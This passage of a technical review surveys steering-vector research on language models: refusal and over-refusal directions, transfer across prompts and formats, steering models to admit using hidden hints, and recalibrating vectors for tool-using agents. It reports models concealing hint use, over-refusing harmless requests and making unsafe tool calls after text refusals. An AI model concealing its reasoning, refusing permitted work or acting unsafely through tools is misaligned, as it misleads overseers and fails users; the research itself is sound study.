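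The directions' effects differed more at moderate strengths. At a strength of 60, Gemma refused 94 to 100 per cent of the prompts that called for refusal, whichever direction Joad and colleagues added. With the safety and XSTest directions, it also refused 96 to 100 per cent of the benign prompts, compared with only 47 to 71 per cent with the other four.

Adjusting the steering strength seems to close much of this gap. With the direction for help with crimes at a strength of 30, the model refused 98 per cent of the prompts that called for refusal and 66 per cent of the benign ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person gave almost the same rates, 100 and 66 per cent, at a strength of 60. Replacing one direction with the other would therefore give a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal after the strength was adjusted. The figures at low strengths are harder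 to trust, because over-refusal was 20 to 29 per cent at a strength of 10, while the test set's design should make it 50 per cent before any steering.

The pattern was also less uniform in the other models. The direction for incomplete questions brought refusal in Llama to only 65 per cent and left both rates in Qwen at about 50 per cent, where they had started. In tests that removed refusal instead of adding it, a direction from one category generally transferred poorly to the others.

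### Refusing for the wrong reason

The steered models often gave a reason for refusing that matched the steering direction instead of the request. For example, a model steered along the direction for unsupported requests was asked how to steal money from an old lady, and it replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons Gemma gave for refusing 25 harmful requests. All the refusals cited a limit on Gemma's abilities when it was steered along the direction for unsupported requests, and safety or ethics when it was steered along the direction for general safety refusals.

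In the other models, the reasons given for refusing matched the direction less closely. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds in both Llama and Qwen. Whether a refusal direction transfers therefore depends on the outcome a developer wants. Many of these directions could make the model decline, but fewer could also make it give the user an accurate explanation.

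The directions might differ because the prompts in each category are about different subjects. Joad and colleagues tested this in Gemma by rewriting prompts to call for another kind of refusal while keeping their subject, then recomputing the direction. When they steered with the direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, 26 of 50 replies cited such limits, compared with 6 without steering. The reverse rewriting had a smaller effect, and two of the six kinds of rewriting had none. The directions therefore seem to depend partly on the reason for refusing, not only on the subject.

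Joad and colleagues broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders to explain why dissimilar directions have similar effects. They found a core set of features common to all 11 categories and others specific to a few. Some of the overlap may again come from comparing most categories with the same benign prompts.

A direction for declining when evidence is missing also had mixed effects in models that process images. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports that the direction increased refusals based on missing visual evidence in most conditions. It also caused some generic refusals and led models to answer some questions they had previously refused.

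### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers want to reduce over-refusal without weakening proper refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied over-refusal by giving Llama-3.1-8B ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" They computed one direction from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless tasks it refused, in both cases subtracting the average for harmless tasks it completed.

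At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41. The over-refusal directions also varied by task, and activations for over-refused prompts were close to those for other prompts with the same task. Maskey and colleagues conclude that an intervention based on harmful requests is a poor way to correct over-refusal, because it affects proper refusals more than over-refusals.

The figure of 0.41 comes from only 48 over-refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis. The completed tasks also included decryption and answering questions from a supplied text. If the average for completed tasks included all of these tasks, the over-refusal direction would partly reflect differences between tasks.

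Maskey and colleagues then extended the data to 12 tasks and 233 over-refusals, two thirds of which came from requests to list keywords. The similarity in Llama rose to 0.67, and in Gemma 3 4B it was 0.90. They also measured how much of the variation among task directions a single direction could capture:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
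| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Over-refusal varied more than harmful refusal in all three models, but the difference was large only in Llama. Joad and colleagues found much less overlap in Gemma 2 9B, where directions from over-refusals and harmful refusals had an average similarity of about 0.10. The two studies used different prompts and different Gemma models, so it is unclear which caused the disagreement. A developer cannot assume that either figure applies to another model.

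### Transfer that works better one way than the other

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the prompts more tightly. They built 213 sets of four questions that share a topic and nearly the same wording. One set asks for a phone number:

- for a character in an invented novel, which the model should refuse because no such number exists
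- for the Library of Congress, which it can answer
- for a resident of the user's apartment building, which it should refuse to protect privacy
- for the building's management office, which it can answer.

Son and colleagues used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, along with versions they had fine-tuned to make both kinds of refusal. They kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. They then trained probes to separate refused questions from their answerable versions:

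| Training data | Test data | Accuracy in six models |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Lack of knowledge | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Safety | Safety | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Safety | Lack of knowledge | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Lack of knowledge | Safety | 0.58 to 0.63 |

Guessing would score 0.50. Safety probes did about as well on knowledge refusals as on new safety examples, but knowledge probes lost most of their accuracy on safety refusals. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, after fine-tuning in the opposite order, and on 125 sets of questions based on XSTest.

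Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot predict this result. Whether a probe transfers also depends on how the target activations vary, which differs between the two targets.

A small example gives similar accuracies. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents refusal in general, averaging 1 for refused questions and −1 for answered ones, and the second represents whether a name is unfamiliar. In the knowledge set, the second entry has the same averages as the first. In the safety set, it averages 0 for both refused and answered questions, because unfamiliar names are equally common in the two groups. The safety direction is then (1, 0) and the knowledge direction is (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.71.

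The example can also include normally distributed noise in every entry. The noise has a variance of 1, except that the second entry has a variance of 9 in the safety set, where names vary widely. On the knowledge set, the safety direction gives average scores of 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 0 classifies 84 per cent of questions correctly. On the safety set, the knowledge direction gives the same average scores, but their standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, so accuracy is only 62 per cent. A similarity weighted by the target's covariance, like the one Ying and colleagues used for truth, would differ between the two targets.

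Son and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the asymmetry. In their account, a model first computes a general decision to refuse and then, in later layers, the specific reason, and safety refusals rely more on the shared first stage. But the asymmetry is already present in early layers, while the signal specific to knowledge refusals becomes clear only in the last few, so the later stage cannot fully explain it.

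Their measure of the common component does not settle the question either, because they define that component as the direction halfway between the two refusal directions, which makes both equally close to it by construction. They also report transfer between the two kinds of refusal only as accuracy, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the errors that the knowledge probes make on safety questions.

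A direction can still steer a model when its probe transfers poorly. Adding either direction made the fine-tuned models refuse more answerable questions of both kinds, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which also covers ambiguous questions, notes that Son and colleagues steered only on questions the model would normally answer. It likewise finds that the directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm overlap only partly.

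## Steering vectors across system prompts, datasets and answer formats

Experiments on refusal mostly test whether a direction for one reason to refuse also works for another. Tan and colleagues kept the behaviour the same and changed the text around it, to test whether a steering vector still works under a different system prompt or after a different user message. They used 40 datasets, most of which measure a single trait, such as a willingness to accept new goals or a belief that no human is watching. Each question offers two options, one of which expresses the trait. Later studies of reliability have largely adopted their measures.

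### Measuring steerability

Before a model picks an option, it gives each possible next token a raw score called a *logit*. Tan and colleagues define the model's propensity towards a trait as

m = logit(option that expresses the trait) − logit(other option)

They steer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, average m over the test questions at each strength, and fit a straight line to the averages. The slope is the vector's *steerability*. If the average m is −2 at a strength of −1, 0 without steering and 2 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 2. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it moves m in the opposite direction to the one intended.

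This measure is precise and takes little compute, but it covers only the choice between two tokens. Developers care more about the text a model writes freely, which is harder to score. Tan and colleagues rely on earlier work in which results on multiple-choice questions generally agreed with those on free text.

### How an average hides inputs pushed the wrong way

Tan and colleagues also computed a slope for each question, using chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. The slopes varied widely within every dataset. For several traits, steering pushed the model away from the trait on almost half of the questions. They call these questions *anti-steerable*.

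Part of the variation between questions comes from the label, a letter or word, attached to the wanted answer. Tan and colleagues randomised the labels when they computed the vectors, but many vectors still worked better when the wanted answer had a particular label, and that label differed between datasets. This explains much of the variation for some traits, but most of it remains unexplained for others.

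Suppose the slope is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 when the wanted answer is B and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when it is A. With equal numbers of each, the average slope is 0.5, which looks like modest success even though the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on half of the questions. If the wanted answer is always A in the target, the average is −0.5. The vector's effect depends on the label, and randomising the label in the source does not remove its influence in the target.

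Steering can raise the average m and still make the model's answers worse. Suppose a model gives the wanted answer to four questions out of ten, each with a margin of m = 0.5, and the other answer to six, each with m = −4. Steering adds 2 to m on the six and subtracts 1 on the four, so the average rises by 0.8. The six questions only reach −2, so their answers stay the same. The four fall to −0.5 and their answers flip, so the model now gives the wanted answer to none of the ten.

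### Changing the system prompt or the user's message

For the transfer tests, Tan and colleagues added one sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." The sentence either replaced the default system prompt or came before the question in the user's message. They tested four changes:

| Prompts used to build the vector | Prompts used to test it |
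|---|---|
| Default | User message encourages the trait |
| Default | User message discourages the trait |
| System prompt encourages the trait | User message discourages it |
| System prompt discourages the trait | User message encourages it |

Traits that were easy to steer when the prompt stayed the same were usually still easy to steer when it changed. The rank correlation between steerability with and without the change was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering effects were smaller on average after the change, especially in Qwen, and some traits became much less steerable.

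A drop like this could mean that the vector transfers badly or that the new prompts are hard to steer with any vector. Tan and colleagues distinguish these explanations with *relative steerability*, which divides the vector's slope on the target by the slope of a vector built on the target itself. If the slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.75. They gave both vectors the same length before measuring the slopes, and left out cases where the target-built vector's slope was below 0.25, because dividing by a small number would mostly amplify noise.

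Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on the two kinds of prompt. Its rank correlation with the gap in unsteered propensity was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. This relationship is weak but inconvenient, since developers usually want steering for situations where the model would otherwise behave differently. Prompts that produced similar unsteered behaviour also produced more similar vectors, with rank correlations of −0.63 and −0.86 between the propensity gap and the vectors' cosine similarity.

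These changes were mild, since the questions and the answer format stayed the same and the added sentence was about the trait itself. So good transfer here is weak evidence about how a vector would affect a new kind of task.

### Different training prompts with similar results

A possible remedy is to compute the vector from prompts that bring out the trait more clearly. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven kinds of training prompt on 36 datasets of the same type, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. The prompts differed in whether they included an instruction to show or avoid the trait, five example answers, or the final answer filled in. The test questions had none of these additions, so most of the vectors had to transfer to plainer prompts than those they were computed from.

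All seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that moved the model towards the trait on average, and none was clearly best. Yet these vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 for the same dataset. The vectors also moved the model the wrong way on 29 to 43 per cent of questions, depending on the kind of prompt, and on 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the dataset.

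*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of the experiments, compares the effects question by question. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind of vector were usually hard to steer with the others, and many of the correlations were above 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. A developer who knows which questions one vector backfires on therefore cannot assume that a replacement will backfire on the same ones.

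Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the trait, and that better training prompts cannot fix this. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one model and one test format. That format may have favoured the vectors whose training prompts resembled it most.

### Predicting steerability from the training activations

If the cause is in the model's representation, the activations used to build a vector should contain some sign of it. Each training question gives one difference between an activation with the trait and one without it, and the vector is the average of these differences. The more their directions vary, the more they cancel, which makes the average shorter and less representative of them. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, and in the least steerable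 they were more than four times as long.

Braun and colleagues measured agreement as the mean cosine similarity between the individual differences and the resulting vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. So did datasets in which the activations with and without the trait overlapped less along the vector. They measured this separation as

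d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along the vector and s₊² and s₋² are their variances.

Agreement between the differences is useful for comparing datasets that use the same kind of prompt, but less useful for choosing between kinds of prompt. Braun found that adding instructions or examples made the differences agree much more. When the prompts had instructions and no answer filled in, ten training pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set in most datasets, but these vectors steered no better than those from other kinds of prompt. The differences probably agreed more because every positive prompt contained one fixed instruction and every negative prompt another, which added the same component to every difference.

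Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several such measures on 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here ‖v‖² is the squared length of the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the variances within each class, summed over all entries of the activations. Across datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation. Within single models the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, and it was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Agreement predicted steerability almost as well, while more elaborate descriptions of the shape of the activations were worse predictors.

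Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability on held-out questions from the same datasets, so these correlations do not concern transfer. They also built artificial activations with a known concept direction, and found that the ratio was high when the steering vector lay close to that direction. But this simulation left out nuisance features, which are the main threat to transfer, because every feature other than the concept varied in the same way in both classes.

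A nuisance feature can raise the ratio. In the earlier example of a probe that relied on format, the activation was (c, 2f), where c was the concept and f the format. The two agreed in 90 per cent of source prompts. The difference of means is then (2, 3.2), with a squared length of 14.24. The variance within each class is 1.44, so the ratio is 14.24 / (2 × 1.44), or 4.9. If format and concept were unrelated, the difference of means would be (2, 0), which represents the concept alone, but the variance within each class would be 4 and the ratio 4 / (2 × 4), or 0.5. A developer who chose the dataset with the higher ratio would pick the vector that mixes format with the concept.

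### Steering a model to admit that it used a hint

In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested larger changes while studying models that follow a hint without mentioning it. They used four hints: the remark by a Stanford professor, a block of XML metadata, a tip about fooling the grader, and an insider tip that the model should consider unethical. They built a vector for each hint on the GPQA questions and tested every vector on every hint, which gives a four-by-four matrix for each model. For the professor's remark, they also tested transfer between BBH, GPQA and MMLU, which gives a three-by-three matrix.

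When they built and tested the vector on the same hint, the share of replies that acknowledged it changed as follows on GPQA:

| Hint | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford professor | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| XML metadata | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Tip about the grader | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Unethical tip | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.18 |

In Gemma-3 4B, the direction had essentially no effect even on the hint and dataset it was found on, so its near-zero results on others are not evidence that it fails to transfer. Relative steerability would also be meaningless, since it would divide one near-zero number by another.

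In Gemma-3 12B, vectors transferred well between hints, as they did between datasets. Matched vectors were not much better, on average, than vectors built for another hint. Nguyen and colleagues compared each transferred effect in all three models with two others, the effect of a vector built and tested on the target and the effect of the transferred vector on its own source:

| Transfer between | Correlation with the effect on the target of its own vector | Correlation with the vector's effect on its source |
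|---|---|---|
| Hints | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Datasets | 0.97 | 0.22 |

The high correlations are partly an artefact, because each pair of effects came from the same test questions and unsteered replies. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions for the two effects, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets. But smaller samples also weaken correlations. After correcting for this, Nguyen and colleagues found both results consistent with a perfect correlation, although the estimate for hints was imprecise.

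The net changes again combine movement in both directions. With the professor's remark on MMLU, 29 per cent of Gemma-3 12B's replies started to acknowledge the hint under steering, as intended, and 3 per cent stopped. On GPQA, 22 per cent started and 16 per cent stopped, so the vector still changed many replies, but often in the wrong direction.

The vector built on BBH raised acknowledgement on MMLU, although its cosine similarity was only 0.04 with the MMLU vector and 0.15 with the GPQA vector. The MMLU and GPQA vectors had a similarity of 0.78 with each other. The BBH vector came from layer 3 and the other two from layers 10 and 15. Later layers may turn a change made at layer 3 into something more like the other vectors, in which case comparing the original directions would understate how much the interventions have in common.

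Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors by adjusting them directly until the steered model was likely to produce chosen text, such as a sentence acknowledging the hint. These vectors were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors at the same layer yet had similar effects, so differences between layers cannot explain every case. On MMLU, vectors built in four different ways raised acknowledgement by 0.24 to 0.28.

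Much of this apparent transfer could simply arise because adding a vector of this size in almost any direction makes Gemma-3 12B mention hints more often on MMLU. That would explain why unrelated vectors had similar effects, and why tripling the steering strength barely changed the effect on MMLU, which was 0.28 at strength 2.5, 0.26 at the middle strength and 0.28 at 7.5. Alternatively, the effect may already have reached its limit at the lowest strength. Random vectors of the same length would help to decide between these explanations, as they did for refusal, but the experiments did not include them.

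The comparison between datasets has two further problems. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer separately for each dataset, using a probe's score on the test questions, so differences between datasets may partly reflect differences between layers. They also used one language model to judge whether replies acknowledged the hint, and did not check its judgements against people's.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

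Changing the answer format can expose parts of a vector that a choice between A and B would hide. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied vectors for seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals. Their prompts gave a few examples of a relation, such as "hot" followed by "cold", and asked the model to continue the pattern. The prompts were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple-choice in English.

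The paper builds two kinds of vector, both by adding up the average outputs of a few *attention heads*, the components in each layer that carry information between token positions. The two kinds differ in how the heads are chosen.

The researchers built a *function vector* from the heads that most influence the answer. To find them, they spoiled a prompt by pairing its example answers with unrelated words. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

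A *concept vector* uses heads whose outputs depend more on the relation than on the format. To find these heads, each head's outputs were compared for every pair of 1,050 prompts. A head ranked highly if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even in different formats. This test does not measure whether the head influences the answer.

In each of the four Llama and Qwen models, the five best heads for function vectors and the five best for concept vectors had none in common. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors mainly reflected prompt format. Function vectors from prompts of the same type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they retained some information about format.

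To compare steering, Opiełka and colleagues used English prompts that mixed two relations. A typical prompt gave three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then a new English word. The models tended to continue with a translation, and the researchers tried to steer them towards the antonym. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" only 2 per cent. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most under steering, in percentage points:

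| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | Beginnings of two French antonyms, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

When the formats matched, the concept vector's gain was 7 points smaller than the function vector's. When the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts, the concept vector still raised "sweet" by 35 points, while the function vector raised it by less than one. The function vector had carried over the bracket that begins an answer in multiple-choice prompts. The function vector from French prompts produced an antonym in the wrong language.

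This is a single example, and it uses antonyms, the relation on which the researchers tuned the steering strength and the number of heads. Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had larger effects than concept vectors when the formats matched, but those effects often disappeared when the formats differed. The effects of concept vectors were smaller but more consistent across formats.

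This trade-off comes from how the heads are selected. A head that helps the model answer a multiple-choice question may do so partly by producing the right layout, and its output adds that layout to the function vector. Selecting heads for consistency across formats removes much of this layout information, but it also leaves out the heads with the most influence on the answer.

Concept vectors also had almost no effect on prompts without examples of the relation. They could strengthen a pattern already in the prompt but could not introduce one. This limits their use in safety, where a developer often wants a behaviour that nothing in the prompt demonstrates. It is also unclear how well concept vectors would work in an entirely new format, because the researchers chose the heads for both kinds of vector using prompts in all three formats.

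The failure of function vectors seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding that nearly perpendicular vectors steer about equally well, but different measures of success may explain this. Braun and colleagues compared only the logits of the two answer options, so they would count a vector as successful if it favoured the wanted option over the other, even if it made an opening bracket the most likely next token. Opiełka and colleagues considered every possible next token, so they could detect the bracket.

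### Personal writing styles

Steering a model to write like a particular person requires controlling many traits at once. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) says existing methods mostly either treat a single trait as present or absent, or use a separate vector for each author. A vector for a single trait such as formality might transfer between authors but would capture little of anyone's style, while using a separate vector for each author means a developer needs new examples every time.

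*LITERARYBIGFIVE* proposes describing each author's style by a set of coordinates in a shared space. A developer could then locate a new author in the space and steer towards that author's coordinates without building a new vector. This assumes that the dimensions found for the original authors also describe the new one, and that each dimension affects the text in the same way when the others change.

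### Forecasting transfer before deployment

Several measurements that need little compute can help a developer decide which behaviours are worth trying to steer. The most direct is steerability on the source prompts. Before any steering, agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio give some indication that a behaviour may be hard to steer. Results from another model also help. Tan and colleagues found that steerability across traits had a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen on the original prompts, and 0.59 after the prompts changed.

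But these measurements compare different behaviours, so they do not predict how much the effect of one behaviour's vector will change from one set of prompts to another. Across Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets, source and target steerability were closely correlated. Those datasets included some traits that were easy to steer and others that were nearly impossible, and the changes of prompt were small, so the ranking of traits stayed mostly the same. In contrast, the effect of a vector for admitting hints on its source prompts was almost unrelated to its effect on other prompts.

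Cosine similarity does not reliably predict transfer either. Vectors with low cosine similarity had similar effects in the experiments on training prompts and hints, but failed to transfer in the experiments on function vectors. Comparing the model's unsteered behaviour on source and target prompts is easy, but the correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 are too weak to justify accepting or rejecting a particular vector.

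The most informative measurement is a test of a steering vector on a sample of the target prompts. If the results on hints hold more widely, the vector can come from another dataset, because the target prompts largely determine the size of the effect. A small sample can leave even the sign of the effect uncertain. With 139 GPQA questions, the estimated effect in Gemma-3 12B was 0.06, with a 90 per cent interval of ±0.09. Narrowing the interval to ±0.03 would take about nine times as many questions, or roughly 1,250.

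The trial should include random vectors and count the replies that change in each direction. It should also examine the whole reply, since comparing two answer options can miss a vector that causes replies in the wrong language or format. These checks require target prompts and a reliable way to judge the replies. Without them, a developer can rule out some unpromising vectors but cannot predict how well the rest will work.

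## Steering vectors moved from chat to tool-using agents

Developers mostly calibrate steering vectors on single chat messages, but they increasingly run the same models as agents. An agent's prompt includes tool descriptions and format rules, and each tool's result, called an *observation*, is added to the text the model processes next. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, tested steering on customer-service transcripts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools. A vector found in chat may still have the right direction for such a transcript but need a different strength.

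Pinto tested this with a vector that makes models refuse harmless requests, computed from chat prompts using Arditi and colleagues' method. Each model received 200 identically worded requests both as ordinary chat messages and inside *ReAct*, an agent format in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the observation before continuing. The tools were dummies that always returned the same results.

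### Why a ratio at one strength is ambiguous

In the first version of the paper, *Present but Rescaled* (July 2026), Pinto compared the two settings with a ratio:

T = effect in the agent setting / effect in chat

The effect is the change in refusal rate at one steering strength. For Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 4, T was 0.06, which makes the vector look almost ineffective in the agent setting.

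A low ratio can arise in two very different ways. Suppose that in chat a vector makes a model refuse half of all harmless requests at a strength of 4 and nearly all of them at 8. In the agent setting, the same curve might be shifted, so that every effect needs 2 more units of strength. Or the curve might be weaker, with one fifth of the chat effect at every strength:

| Strength | Chat | Agent, shifted curve | Agent, weaker curve |
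|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| 8 | 99% | 90% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 20% |

At strength 4, the ratio is 0.2 for both agent curves. If the curve has shifted, raising the strength to 6 restores the original effect. If the curve is weaker, no strength will produce more than 20 per cent refusals. A test at strength 10 would distinguish the two curves, but the shifted curve would have a ratio of 0.99 there, which would make it look as if nothing had changed.

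Pinto later tested many more strengths and found the same ambiguity in real models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. Opposite shifts could also produce similar ratios. In 9 of 80 comparisons between a case that needed more strength in the agent setting and one that needed less, the intervals around the two ratios overlapped.

### The midpoint difference

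*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses how the effect of steering changes with its strength in a simplified model of next-token prediction. The curve of effect against strength is S-shaped, and its horizontal position depends on the context. At very large strengths the output hardly depends on the prompt, so comparing chat and agent settings there reveals little about how they differ at usable strengths.

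Pinto fits an S-shaped curve in each setting, with parameters for its lower and upper plateaus, its steepness and its midpoint m. The midpoint is the strength at which the effect is halfway between the plateaus. The *midpoint difference* then replaces the ratio:

dEC₅₀ = m(agent) − m(chat)

In the invented example, the midpoint moves by 6 − 4 = 2 for the shifted curve and by 0 for the weaker one, whose upper plateau falls instead. A researcher therefore needs both the midpoints and the plateaus.

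Fitting such a curve takes more data than computing a ratio. Pinto required at least five strengths in each setting, spanning at least a fourfold range and including values on both sides of the midpoint. The earlier experiments had tried several strengths in both settings for 25 combinations of model, task and layer, but only one met this standard. Pinto therefore ran new experiments, counting a reply as a refusal only if it was coherent.

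On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reached half of its effect at a strength of 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent setting. The first version used a strength of 4, which is below both values and on the part of the curve where a small shift changes the ratio most. On Qwen2.5-7B, the strength needed for half effect fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting, or 62 per cent of the chat value. The percentage was the same on Gemma-3-12B. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear shift.

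A developer who kept the chat strength would therefore steer Llama too weakly as an agent and Qwen2.5-7B too strongly. For Llama and both Qwen models, shifting or stretching the chat curve sideways matched the agent results better than scaling it vertically. But Pinto's tests rejected a pure shift, so one number does not describe the whole change, because the adjustment in strength needed to reach a quarter of the effect differs from the adjustment needed to reach three quarters.

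The vector did reach the later layers in the agent setting. In the first version, Pinto found that activations in those layers extended 83 to 116 per cent as far along the direction as they did in chat, across three models. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the residual stream carries an added vector forwards whether or not the later layers respond to it.

Pinto rejects the explanation that the shifts occur because activations are larger in agent prompts, which makes a vector of fixed length relatively smaller. That explanation predicts a shift in the same direction for every model. Longer transcripts, in which the vector acts on more tokens, accounted for only a minority of the shift.

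### What the midpoint study leaves open

The evidence that models move in opposite directions depends on Llama's result, and so does the argument against activation size as the explanation. Pinto's main fit included very high steering strengths, at which the vector separated the two settings no better than random vectors did. Without those strengths, Llama's midpoint difference was still positive, but its interval included zero.

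Pinto excluded OLMo-2-7B, which would have been a second model that needed more strength. At a strength of 43, none of its 200 chat replies and only 2 of its agent replies were coherent, so the fitted midpoint partly reflected the model becoming incoherent. That left four models for inducing refusal.

Besides the difference in format, only the chat prompt contained an instruction to comply with requests. Leaving out this instruction could make refusals easier to induce, which may explain part of the lower midpoints in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B but would not explain Llama's higher midpoint.

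Pinto tried to forecast the midpoint difference from activations measured before the model generates any text. The forecast accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation across four cases, but only under one definition of the measurement. Under the definitions Pinto considered defensible, it did worse than guessing the average. Pinto then recorded a prediction for a model that had not yet been run, and the prediction failed both tests set in advance.

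It is also unclear which part of the agent prompt causes the shift. Pinto planned to edit the format rules while keeping the task fixed, but cancelled the experiment when preliminary checks provided no reliable way to choose the edits.

### A tool-call vector that needed recalibration

A direction transfers if some strength produces the intended effect in the new setting while the output stays coherent. The strength transfers only if the same number still produces about the same effect. Gong and colleagues found a clear case, in a harmless behaviour, where the direction transferred but the strength did not.

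One study examined whether a model calls a tool or replies in text, using pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. With "write", Qwen3-8B called a tool that writes files, and with "discuss" it replied in text. The steering vector was a difference of means computed from 300 pairs. On new pairs, adding this vector at a strength of 1 always produced a tool call, and subtracting it always prevented one.

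In the customer-service transcripts, adding the same vector at the same strength produced a tool call on 70 per cent of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Subtracting it prevented 37 per cent of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5 per cent of decisions, so the direction had transferred from short coding prompts to long transcripts about other subjects.

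Adding the vector changed fewer decisions in the transcripts than on the coding prompts, even though it raised the logit of the token that opens a tool call by more (19.4 on average, compared with 7.4). The model was probably further from calling a tool in the transcripts to begin with.

Format rules can cause this kind of difference. When Gong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B only the template for a tool call, without the role instructions or tool descriptions, it called a tool almost every time, even for "discuss" requests. When they gave it everything except the template, it almost never called one. Steering by the same amount along the same direction can therefore have very different effects under different formats.

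In another model, Granite-3.3-8B, a modest increase in strength made steering much more effective. Gong and colleagues tested the model on requests that imply a need for a tool without asking for one, such as a remark that the user has not got round to a task. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 1 prevented 36 per cent of tool calls. At 1.5 it prevented 89 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a random vector.

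Gong and colleagues rescaled the vector for web searches, database queries and emails, using labelled examples from each new domain. The rescaled vector changed every decision in both directions in Qwen3-8B, but only 43 per cent on average in Granite, so rescaling this way is not always enough. A developer without labelled examples would need another way to choose the vector's strength.

Sometimes the strength carries over as well. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) took a tool-use direction from a setup with three tools and applied it to six other tools at a fixed strength. The direction made calls to all six less likely, and in five cases it had a larger effect than a vector built for that specific tool. But the source prompts already contained tools, so this was a smaller change than moving from chat to an agent.

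### Refusals in text followed by unsafe tool calls

Models also refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools, even without steering. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, changed the prompt in steps to find out when this happens. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 per cent of harmful requests in chat and 96 per cent with a system prompt that described it as an agent. With the tools visible but instructions to reply in conversation, it refused at most 55 per cent. With instructions to call a tool, it refused 10 per cent. Across eight models, the refusal rate fell by a total of 16 to 84 percentage points.

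The models' activations still clearly indicated whether a request was harmful, and this signal transferred between chat and tool prompts. But with tools, the models refused only when the signal was much stronger, as if they applied a higher threshold to it.

This might suggest that inducing refusal always takes more strength in an agent, but Pinto did not find that. However, Pinto used harmless requests and dummy tools, and scored the text rather than the tool calls.

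Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had a chat version and two versions with tools, one phrased to pressure the model. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as retrieving protected health information.

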